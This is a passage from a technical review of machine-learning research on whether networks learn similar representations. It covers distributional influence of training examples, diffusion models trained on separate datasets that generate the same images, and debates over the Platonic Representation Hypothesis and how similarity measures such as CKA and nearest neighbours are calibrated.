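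√((difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²).

Suppose removing one example shifts the average output by 0.3 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged at 0.5. Removing another shifts the average by 0.1 but increases the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1. The Wasserstein distances are 0.3 and about 0.51, so the second example matters more by this measure, although its mean influence is smaller. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression task, where removing a training point with a modest effect on the average made the networks' outputs differ much more from one another.

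Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict the new distribution without retraining by taking networks trained on the full data and adjusting each one's weights by the amount that influence functions predict. The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is unrealistic for neural networks. They prove, under weaker assumptions, that the formula also approximates the result of tracing an example's contribution through every step of a long training run. On a small regression task, the two calculations had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. On MNIST, the method identified examples whose removal would make the outputs less variable, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

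This approach also helps explain why influence methods often look bad in tests that retrain without a single example. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution very little compared with the variation between runs. If the effect is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, it takes about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it to bring the standard error down to half the effect. If the effect is a hundredth, it takes about 80,000 of each.

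Distributional influence could show which training examples make networks trained from different seeds agree on a new input. Two architectures might respond alike on average but depend on different examples for that agreement.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Best used to find out | Training runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-and-gradient kernel | Whether two networks represent and use the same inputs alike at one layer | One per network, plus repeats for the ceiling |
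| Neural tangent kernel | Whether learning from one input would affect others alike | One per network, plus repeats; needs much more memory |
| ModelDiff with datamodels | Which features two training procedures use differently | 5,000 to 120,000 per procedure |
| ModelDiff with TRAK | The same, at lower cost | About 5 to 100 per procedure |
| f-INE | Which examples mattered in one run | One, plus repeats to check stability |
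| Distributional influence | Which examples affect the variation between seeds | Dozens on the full data |

The figure for distributional influence follows from how hard it is to estimate a spread. If the outputs are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from fifty runs has an error of about 10 per cent.

When two trained networks are already available, starting with the feature-and-gradient kernel takes the least compute. ModelDiff is more useful for deciding between training procedures, because it helps researchers find a specific feature to test. TRAK reduces ModelDiff's compute to a practical level, but each procedure should have at least two separate sets of runs so that researchers can compare differences between procedures with differences between repeats. All the influence comparisons require the networks to share training examples, since otherwise their vectors have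 no matching entries.

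## Networks trained on separate data

A stronger test of whether two networks learn the same thing is to train them on datasets with no examples in common. If the networks still agree, the agreement must come from something the datasets share or from the networks and their training, rather than from memorising the same examples.

The most striking results of this kind come from diffusion models, networks that generate images by gradually removing noise.

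### Why a perfect fit can only copy

During training, random noise with standard deviation σ turns a clean image x into a noisy one, y. The network learns to output an image f(y) that is as close as possible to x. Many clean images could have led to the same y, and the output with the lowest average squared error is their mean, weighted by how probable each one is given y. This output also determines the score,

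score(y) = (f(y) − y) / σ²,

which points from the noisy image towards more probable ones. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the direction of the score while the noise level falls.

A finite training set changes what the best output is. If only the training images x₁, …, x_N could have produced y, it is

f(y) = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

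Suppose each image is a single pixel and the training set consists of the values −1 and 1. For y = 0.2, the best output is 0.20 when σ is 1, 0.98 when σ is 0.3 and 1.00 when σ is 0.1. As the noise falls, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest training image, so generation ends with a copy of it. A network that perfectly fit a different training set, −0.7 and 1.4, would turn the same y into −0.7 at low noise.

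Classifiers that fit the same random labels can still disagree on new images, but two diffusion models that had perfectly memorised the same training images would generate the same images from the same noise. Noise can turn a training image into any input, so the loss constrains the network's output for every input, and only one function fits perfectly. Agreement between diffusion models can therefore distinguish learning from memorising only when the models were trained on separate data.

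### Two sets of faces

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of 80 × 80 pixel images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. It first removed near-duplicates, defined as images with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Each network had 7.6 million weights and was a U-Net, a convolutional design that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. The two networks in a pair then each generated an image from the same starting noise.

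| Faces in each set | What the two networks generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of faces from their own training sets |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training face, but distorted in places |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same face as each other, unlike any in either training set |

Kadkhodaie and colleagues plot the cosine similarities as histograms and give no averages. As the training sets grow, the two networks' images become more similar to each other and less similar to their closest training images. With 100,000 training faces, the networks remove noise from unseen faces just as well as from training faces.

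The result held for photographs of bedrooms and for a smaller architecture with 700,000 weights, which needed only 20,000 bedroom pictures per set at 32 × 32 pixels. But from some starting points, the two networks' images diverged about halfway through generation and ended as different faces.

Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, replicated the main result and found similar behaviour with two other training objectives. They also tested whether memorised faces act as attractors, meaning images the network returns to after a disturbance. They added noise to a face, removed it with a network trained on ten faces, and repeated the process. The noise moved the image by a distance of about 8.1, but the two denoised versions were only about 0.3 apart. With a network trained on 100,000 faces, the two denoised images were much further apart.

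*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes an intermediate phase at the start of the transition, in which extra attractors appear that don't correspond to single training examples. The distorted faces from sets of 1,000 may be such attractors.

*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) is a broader replication that trained U-Nets and transformers on separate sets of 300 to 30,000 images. Networks trained on 1,000 images or fewer largely reproduced their training data, while those trained on 3,000 or more generated images that were no closer to their own training set than to the other network's. Agreement between the networks rose with the size of the set, and a U-Net and a transformer trained on separate sets of 30,000 faces also generated similar images.

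Wang and colleagues point out that the same test would not compare GANs fairly. Rotating a GAN's random inputs leaves the distribution of its images unchanged, so two GANs could learn the same distribution and still turn the same input into different images. Diffusion models avoid this ambiguity because the starting noise is defined on the same pixel grid as the final image.

### Agreement comes before memorising

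How closely two networks' outputs match also depends on how long the networks train. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained two diffusion models on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and compared their images throughout training. At first, the models generated nearly identical images from the same noise. Once they began memorising, their images steadily diverged, and each model's images became more like its own training data.

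Very early agreement is weak evidence of learning, because two networks that had learned little more than the average face would also agree. Favero and colleagues reduced this problem by whitening the images, which rescales them so that every direction of variation counts equally. Otherwise, features most faces share could dominate the similarity score.

In a second experiment, they trained models with about 500 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and measured when copying began. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The training time before copying began grew in proportion to the number of training images. After 262,144 training steps, 1 per cent of the images generated by the model with the largest training set were copies, compared with all of the images from the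 models with smaller sets. The model trained on 16,384 images produced no copies when they stopped training at the onset of copying. The same proportional relationship held for a diffusion model trained on text.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained a U-Net with 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces. They measured how many training steps it took to reach its best image quality and how many it took to start copying training images. Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image. By this rule, a network trained on 1,024 faces generates good new images from about step 100,000 to about step 307,000, and one trained on 4,096 faces does so until about step 1.2 million. With fewer than about 330 faces, copying begins before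 the images are good. Doubling the network's width halved both step counts.

Gradient coherence may explain why the time needed to memorise individual images depends on the size of the training set, while the time needed to learn shared patterns does not. Because the loss is an average over N images, the gradient from a shared pattern stays about as strong as N grows, while the gradient from any one image shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Favero and colleagues derive a similar result for a simplified model, in which the time needed to learn the small region around each training image grows in proportion to N.

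Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed the proportional rule on CIFAR-10, but their results conflict with those of Bonnaire and colleagues on how to measure training time. With batches of 16 to 128 images, Marion and Wu found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before memorising began, so the onset depended on how often the network had seen each image. Bonnaire and colleagues also trained with the whole dataset in every batch, so that each step showed every image once. Larger sets still took proportionally more steps, and therefore more showings of each image, before memorising began.

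The two patterns can't both hold at every batch size. Adding images to a batch may stop speeding up memorising once the batch is large. The difference may also come from the training algorithms, since Marion and Wu used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, while Bonnaire and colleagues used a fixed step size with momentum. Either way, large datasets postpone memorising for a long time. Marion and Wu consider this enough to explain why practical diffusion models seldom copy, and argue that researchers should now study what the models learn before they start memorising.

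### Disagreement at low noise

Generating an image from pure noise mostly tests whether two networks agree on its overall structure. Pavlova and Wei tested finer details by adding a little noise to real faces and comparing the directions in which two networks, trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces, moved the noisy images. The directions had a high cosine similarity at a noise level of σ = 1, but only 0.55 at σ = 0.001. Over repeated denoising steps, the two networks' images moved closer together when the initial noise was strong and further apart when it was weak.

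These cosines need a baseline, because both networks are removing the same noise. In an image with 6,400 pixels, noise with σ = 1 has a length of about 80. If each network removes it but makes an error of length 15 in its estimate of the face, and the two errors are unrelated, the cosine is still 80² / (80² + 15²), or 0.97. With σ = 0.001, the noise has a length of only 0.08, and unrelated errors of length 0.07 would reduce the cosine to 0.57. Errors of that size are invisible, at less than a thousandth of the brightness range per pixel.

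So high similarity at high noise is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, and low similarity at low noise may reflect tiny differences. These can still matter when a diffusion model has to remove small disturbances, such as adversarial changes to an image. Pavlova and Wei found that for noise below σ = 0.05, denoising moved images further from the clean originals. Kadkhodaie and colleagues stopped generation at that level, so the nearly identical faces their networks generated don't show whether the networks agree at lower noise.

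### Shared statistics or shared bias

Two networks trained on independent datasets can agree and both be wrong. If the outputs of such networks have variance v around their average, the expected squared difference between two of them is 2v. This difference does not depend on the bias, which is the distance between the average output and the correct one. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore define generalisation as low variance and examine bias separately.

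They found that their networks share a bias. When a network removes noise, it preserves some patterns in the image and suppresses others. Their networks preserved wave-like patterns that follow the outlines and smooth areas of the image. This suits photographs, but the networks did it even when another method was better. For example, one dataset consisted of images of discs that differed only in position (two numbers), size, and the brightness of the disc and background. For weak noise, the best method preserves only five patterns, one for each of these numbers. The trained network preserved those five but also preserved wave-like ones, so some noise remained.

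Because a U-Net and a transformer agree, a bias specific to one architecture is a less likely explanation, though the two may share some biases. Wang and colleagues found a simpler possible explanation in the data. They calculated what a purely linear denoiser, which uses only the mean and covariance of the training images, would generate. If the starting noise lies 1.5 standard deviations along a main direction of variation, such as overall brightness, the linear denoiser generates an image about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean in that direction. Two large random sets of faces have almost the same mean and covariance, so the linear denoiser generates almost the same image for each set from the same starting noise. These images looked much like those from the neural networks.

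The linear explanation is incomplete. Networks trained on separate datasets differed by much more than it predicts, and its predictions of which starting noises would lead to the largest differences had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the results.

Wang and colleagues also sorted faces along one of the main directions in which they vary, to create sets with different means or covariances. Networks trained on these sets agreed much less than networks trained on random sets. This supports the linear explanation, but the sorting may also have changed other properties of the sets. The experiment therefore shows that the datasets need to be alike, but not that the mean and covariance matter most.

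### A theory of the transition

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, study a model that needs no training. It estimates each pixel by averaging that pixel's value over all the training images, giving more weight to images that better match the noisy image in a small patch around the pixel. Different pixels can draw on different training images, so the result can be a new picture.

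The model's behaviour depends on the mutual information I between the noisy patch and the clean image, which measures how much the patch reveals about the image it came from. With N training images, the model memorises if

I ≥ ln N,

and generalises otherwise. When it generalises, about N·e^(−I) training images remain plausible. If I is 9 nats, then e⁹ is about 8,100. With 100,000 training images, about 12 remain plausible and the model averages over them. With 1,000, the patch is enough to identify a single image, which the model copies. A larger patch reveals more and stronger noise reveals less, so the model has to use smaller patches as the noise falls if it is to avoid copying.

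Hunt and colleagues compared this model with U-Nets and transformers trained on separate halves of four datasets. The model predicted individual generated images well, with a typical r² of about 0.9 after 10 to 30 epochs, and less well as training continued. A restriction to local patches, applied to both datasets, is therefore enough to produce much of the early agreement. However, the model has no training process, so it can't explain why networks that agree at first later memorise. Hunt and colleagues also note that it can't represent other biases, such as a preference for linear functions.

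Limited capacity may matter too. Bonnaire and colleagues propose that a network cannot memorise a dataset above a certain size, which depends on the network, however long it trains. A network trained on 32,768 faces should start copying after nearly 10 million steps, according to the rule of 300 steps per image, but the gap between training and test loss was still small after 11 million.

The design of the original experiment also suggests that capacity plays a role. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained every network for 1,000 epochs in batches of 512, so networks trained on 1,000 and 100,000 faces saw each face equally often and took about two steps per face. Only the smaller set led to partial copying. A thousand faces contain 6.4 million pixels, fewer than the network's 7.6 million weights, while 100,000 contain 640 million. This comparison is an imprecise measure of capacity because neighbouring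 pixels are so alike, but the difference is large. In the replication by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, every network trained for 50,000 steps, so smaller sets also had more training per image.

These explanations are compatible, and several may apply at once. Further experiments with pairs of networks trained on separate data could help to separate them:

| Possible reason for agreement | Experiment | Result that would support it |
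|---|---|---|
| Shared mean and covariance | Subtract the linear prediction from both networks' images | What remains is no more alike than for unrelated images |
| Bias towards local patterns | Rearrange the pixels of every face in the same random way before training | The networks agree less than on ordinary faces |
| Too little training to memorise | Continue training far beyond the predicted onset | The networks diverge |
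| Too little capacity to memorise | Do the same with networks of several widths | Only the wider networks diverge |

The experiment with rearranged pixels would be especially informative. Rearranging the pixels rearranges the mean and covariance in the same way, so the linear prediction remains exactly as good, but neighbouring pixels no longer come from neighbouring parts of the original image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 faces rearranged in this way and found that it removed noise much less well than one trained on ordinary faces, although the best possible denoiser would do equally well on both. They do not report whether a second network, trained on different rearranged faces, would agree with the first.

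## Do networks converge as they grow more capable?

The diffusion models that generated the same faces had trained on separate photographs, but they shared a task and a source of data. A stronger claim is that networks trained on different tasks and data sources also learn similar representations of the world, and that these become more similar as the networks become more capable.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

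*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images and text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, as networks see only training data.

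"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. It grouped them by how well they handled a standard set of new tasks, then used mutual nearest neighbours to measure how similar the models in each group were. The most capable models had more similar representations than the weaker ones.

An image model and a language model can't process the same input, so Huh and colleagues compared them using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found its ten nearest images in the image model and its caption's ten nearest captions in the language model, and counted the matches. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more matches it had with the image models.

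The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of an image's ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 image-caption pairs, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a representation has to serve, the more constraints it has to satisfy, so fewer representations are suitable. Larger networks can compute more functions, so if a best representation exists, two large networks are more likely to both get close to it. Training also favours simple solutions, and they expect this bias to grow with network size, which would stop large networks from using their spare capacity in idiosyncratic ways.

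To say what networks might converge on, they describe an idealised world made up of discrete events. A network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from randomly paired ones. If it succeeds perfectly, its representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b close together. Suppose snow and sledges each make up 1 per cent of observations, and the pair has a probability of 0.1 per cent. The ratio is 10 and its logarithm is 2.3. If every event has exactly one image and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images and text, so a network trained on either ends up with the same dot products.

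Real captions break this assumption because they leave out information that is in the image. The caption "an animal", for example, gives a language model no information about whether the image shows a cat or a dog. Huh and colleagues therefore expect the information shared by the two inputs to limit how closely the models agree. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and image models.

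Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise further problems with the derivation. A layer with at most a few thousand units can match the formula for billions of observations only if the table of logarithms has an unusually simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does. It is also unclear why the formula should apply to language models, which don't train on this task.

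### Neighbours or the whole geometry

If two networks had the same dot products between inputs, every distance between inputs would also be the same. Having the same nearest neighbours is a much weaker result.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of image and language models, using their shuffling procedure to remove the effects of layer width and of searching for the best pair of layers. They then correlated each similarity score with the language models' capability.

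| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with video, although the smaller video models showed no clear trend even for neighbours. They found no agreement after calibration when they used a version of CKA that compares only short distances. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart the inputs are. They present it as a refinement, since networks that agreed on every distance would also agree on neighbours.

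The original evidence that the whole geometry converges was not strong. Bangachev and colleagues point out that Huh and colleagues themselves reported only a very weak trend with CKA. This is compatible with a raw correlation of 0.86, because a correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how much it rises.

### Does calibration remove a real trend?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calibration can make a real trend disappear. The chance level of CKA depends on how many directions a layer's activations vary in, so it differs between layers. When researchers report the best score over all pairs of layers, the calibration threshold tends to be set by the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that matches best.

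Suppose a small language model's best CKA with an image model is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.10. Its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.33. A larger model's best CKA is 0.50, but one of its layers varies in many directions and raises the threshold to 0.35. Its calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or 0.23. The calibrated score falls even though the best match improved and the layers that produced it may have had a low chance level.

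Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, each compared with 17 image models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score.

| Language models | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers, or only last layers, the direction of the trend in calibrated CKA did not change in any of the four families. They conclude that whether the whole geometry converges remains an open question.

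That conclusion seems right, but their explanation is incomplete. They predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the trend in LLaMA-1, but the trend reversed, to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA were also tested at only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

More worryingly, the trend can reverse depending on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. With clipping, the middle layers of larger BLOOMZ models agreed more with image models, with trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbours after subtracting the chance level. Without it, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but clipping affected the neighbour measure as much as CKA, so the Aristotelian hypothesis also needs to be checked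 without clipping.

### Structure without exact distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that neighbour lists and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, the paper builds a minimum spanning tree for each representation, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two trees share. This measure is global but ignores exact distances.

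After calibration, all 204 pairs of image and language models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You et al. conclude that global structure also converges, as long as distances don't have to match.

A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise swapping in that link for a longer one would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by two trees. The remaining shared links exceeded chance in at least 93 per cent of pairs, so the trees agree somewhat beyond nearest neighbours, but the study did not establish that this agreement increases with model size. The trees therefore add little evidence of global convergence.

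You and colleagues also tested distances directly, by giving each shared neighbour a weight of

exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its distances in the two models, after rescaling. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. A 10 per cent difference in distance gives a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, but only 0.39 when τ is 0.1. The neighbour score fell to 86 per cent of its original value at τ = 1, 39 per cent at 0.1 and 6 per cent at 0.01.

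The formula itself produces a fall, so You and colleagues rely more on the finding that the trend with model size flattened as the test became stricter. The three percentages still suggest rough agreement on distances, because they are close to what one would get if the two distances typically differed by somewhat under a fifth. However, most distances in wide layers may be similar anyway, which would make rough agreement easy to reach.

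### The number of inputs

The number of inputs also affects how a neighbour score should be read. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overlap between image and language models collapses on larger sets of inputs, and concludes that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues discuss this paper, and in their own test the median overlap with k = 10 fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384.

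The score expected by chance falls even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006. The measured score therefore rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance, even though its raw value dropped sharply. With k fixed, a larger set requires finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased k in proportion to the number of images, the score stayed nearly stable.

Some models agree on fine distinctions. Between Pythia models trained from different seeds, the overlap with k = 10 hardly changed as the set grew. Between pairs of image models, it fell by about 14 per cent with each doubling of the set, and between image and language models by about 33 per cent. So image and language models seem to agree mainly on coarser structure, although the collapse in overlap is partly an effect of the measure.

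### Shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues suggest why different networks might place the same inputs near each other but at different distances. Each input has a few attributes, such as "outdoors" or "contains a dog", and a network represents it roughly as a sum of directions, one per attribute. The directions and their strengths differ between networks. Inputs that share many attributes are close together in any good network, but the exact distances depend on the strengths.

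One study applied sparse autoencoders to 30 representations from image, text and combined models. Neighbour overlap between models was usually higher for the sparse features than for the original activations, especially when one model used images and the other text.

This supports the idea but does not establish it. Bangachev and colleagues also found that subtracting the average activation raised the overlap for every pair of models. Before comparing sparse features, they removed any that were active on more than 10 per cent of inputs. Part of the gain may therefore come from removing what most inputs have in common, whether or not the remaining features correspond to real attributes.

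### The untrained models that agreed more

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They recorded the activations at the last token of each problem, before the model began its answer. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they also compared untrained versions with random weights.

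| Models compared | CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that training drives models apart from a similar starting point, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies.

The CKA scores alone can't support this, because they aren't corrected for chance. With 800 inputs, two unrelated layers of 3,000 independent units would score 0.79. The chance level for real activations is lower, but training may change it, so some or all of the gap could come from a difference in chance levels. The neighbour scores are better evidence, since chance is about 0.006 in both cases, and they show that the untrained models agreed more on these problems.

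The similarity between untrained models may simply reflect overlap in the problems' wording. In an untrained transformer, attention tends to spread almost evenly over the text, so the last token's activations contain something close to an average of random token vectors. Two problems that share many tokens therefore have similar activations, whatever the model's random weights. The problems also came from four benchmarks with different formats, which would strengthen this effect.

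Training would replace this crude similarity with learned features, on which models can differ. Models with little training may therefore agree more than well-trained ones, but that doesn't mean that training made them diverge. To test whether it does, researchers would need to remove the effect of shared wording and follow the same models through training.

The trained models differed mainly in their later layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The unweighted mean of the two is 0.57, close to the overall score of 0.61. In the earlier layers, the trained models were as similar as the untrained ones, so the drop in overall similarity relative to untrained models may come entirely from the later layers.

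Usama and Chang interpret this as agreement on how to process inputs and disagreement on how to reason. But the last layers at this position mostly prepare the first token of the answer. Two models that reason alike could still begin their answers differently, or split the first word into different tokens. Settling the question would require intervening on the mechanisms themselves.

In another of their controls, CKA was 0.000 at the embedding layer, where a model looks up a vector for each token. They attribute this to differences in vocabulary, but there is a simpler explanation. At that layer, the last position contains information only about the last token, so if every prompt ended with the same token, as is common with chat models, there would be no variation between prompts to compare.

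Agreement was also higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). If models converge because they represent reality correctly, the opposite should hold. The gap was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics.

By contrast, Morcos and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that training made their image classifiers more alike. Training can therefore raise or lower a similarity score, depending on the measure, the inputs and the models. Usama and Chang's result shows that a high raw score is poor evidence of learned convergence, but not that networks diverge as they become more capable.

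### What causes the similarity?

More capable models usually have more parameters, more training data and newer architectures, so a correlation between capability and similarity can't show what causes it. Experiments that change one factor at a time are more useful, though few hold the others fully constant.

The diffusion experiments suggest that shared statistics matter more than shared examples, but the amount of data matters too. Bangachev and colleagues compared how language models and text-embedding models represent common and rare English words. Agreement was higher for common words, and the shortfall in agreement for rarer words was roughly proportional to 1/√frequency, as expected if it came from random error in learning each word. The pattern held within individual parts of speech and among single-token words. Differences in architecture or objective can't explain it, because the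 comparison is between words within the same pairs of models.

CLIP, which learns to match images with text, agreed more closely with language models than other image models did, but it agreed less after being fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs. The architecture and starting weights were the same, so the new training caused the change, though it altered both the data and the task. Usama and Chang also cite a 2025 study by Li, Vu and colleagues that identifies overlap in datasets and tasks as causes of similarity.

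Shi and colleagues isolated the objective in a small artificial world with known distances. They calculated the best solutions for two contrastive objectives, which reward a network for bringing related inputs together and pushing unrelated ones apart. With enough data, one objective recovers the true squared distances D, while the other produces

2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a setting of the objective. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same but the proportions are not. With 17 billion simulated examples, 94 of 96 pairs of solutions agreed on the order of all distances among eight test inputs, yet more data did not make the distances themselves match.

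This explanation of the Aristotelian pattern doesn't fit real image and language models. A fit that allowed any order-preserving distortion of distances explained only about 0.1 per cent more of their disagreement than a straight-line fit. Most of the disagreement is in the order of the distances, meaning which inputs are farther apart than others.

Shi and colleagues also trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their inputs and reconstruct them. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs trained on finite data agreed closely on neighbours or distances, whatever the size of the training set. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. Many solutions reconstruct the data equally well, and weight decay leads every run to the same one. This fits the earlier finding by Braun and colleagues that favouring small weights and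 activations can narrow the range of possible representations.

In larger networks trained on images, neighbours depended less on the training method than Shi and colleagues' theory predicted. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of networks agreed on neighbours even without weight decay.

Architecture seemed to have a small effect in the comparisons of Pythia with Mamba and of a U-Net with a transformer. However, a shared architecture can produce agreement before any learning, as it did in the untrained language models.

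Feather and colleagues' metamer results suggest that training networks to resist adversarial changes makes them agree more about which images are equivalent, though the networks compared also differed in architecture.

The Platonic hypothesis depends on the structure of the world being a cause of convergence. This cause is the hardest to isolate because every dataset comes from the same world. Huh and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence. They built one representation of colours from how often the colours appear near each other in photographs, and another from language models. Both resembled the way people perceive colours. However, people chose what to photograph and what to write about, so both sources reflect human interests as well as physics.

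Simulated environments give researchers more control. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares networks that learn to predict the same environment and reports evidence that they converge, within limits that depend on architecture. A further study could change the environment's rules while keeping its appearance, the architecture and the task fixed.

### Which differences count?

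Yao and colleagues object that nobody can judge the hypothesis until it specifies which differences between representations count. If two representations count as the same whenever an invertible linear transformation maps one to the other, convergence can become trivial in wide layers. If absolute distances must match, convergence is almost impossible for models with different widths and objectives. Current studies use standards between these two, but those standards come from their similarity measures rather than from the hypothesis. Whether models converge also depends on the inputs, since two models may agree on Wikipedia images and differ on medical scans.

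Shi and colleagues make some of these choices explicit by arranging the measures in a lattice, a partial order from stricter to weaker. Exact agreement on all distances, up to a common scale, implies agreement on their order. Agreement on order implies agreement on neighbours and on spanning trees, but neither of these implies the other. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about the same models without either being wrong. The lattice does not settle which kind of agreement should count as convergence.

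*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the phrase "model of reality", arguing that the statistical model Huh and colleagues describe is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This seems partly a matter of wording, because the network's dot products do match a definite table of numbers in Huh and colleagues' idealised world. Their assumption that each event has exactly one image and one sentence is a more serious weakness.

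Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a problem from the philosophy of mind. Suppose a state in a network occurs when the input shows a dog, but also when it shows a horse in poor light. From this correlation alone, we can't tell whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "dog or dimly lit horse" and is always right. We still couldn't tell if two networks shared exactly the same state. Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on how the rest of the network uses the state, so similarity scores alone can't show that networks are converging on reality. They accept that the evidence may support the more modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

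The competing claims imply different tests:

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks converge on the whole geometry | Debiased CKA rises with capability at layers chosen in advance, however researchers prepare the activations | It stays flat even as models improve and captions become more detailed |
| Networks converge only on neighbours | Neighbour overlap rises while debiased CKA stays flat, with the same layers and preparation | Both rise, or neither does |
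| Training drives language models apart | Agreement beyond shared wording falls during training | It rises |
| The structure of the world causes convergence | Networks agree less when the rules of their simulated worlds differ | They agree just as much |

The tests involving capability need more models than the present studies have. Shi and colleagues' language models have at most 30 billion parameters. Bangachev and colleagues, whose largest model has 4 billion, estimate that current frontier models have more than a trillion.

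Researchers could more easily estimate a ceiling against which to judge the score of 0.16. Some image collections have several captions for each photograph, written by different people. Researchers could give the same language model one set of captions and then another, and measure how many neighbours match. If the overlap were 0.2, a score of 0.16 between images and text would be close to the most that such captions allow. If it were 0.8, variation between captions would leave most of the difference between image and language models unexplained.
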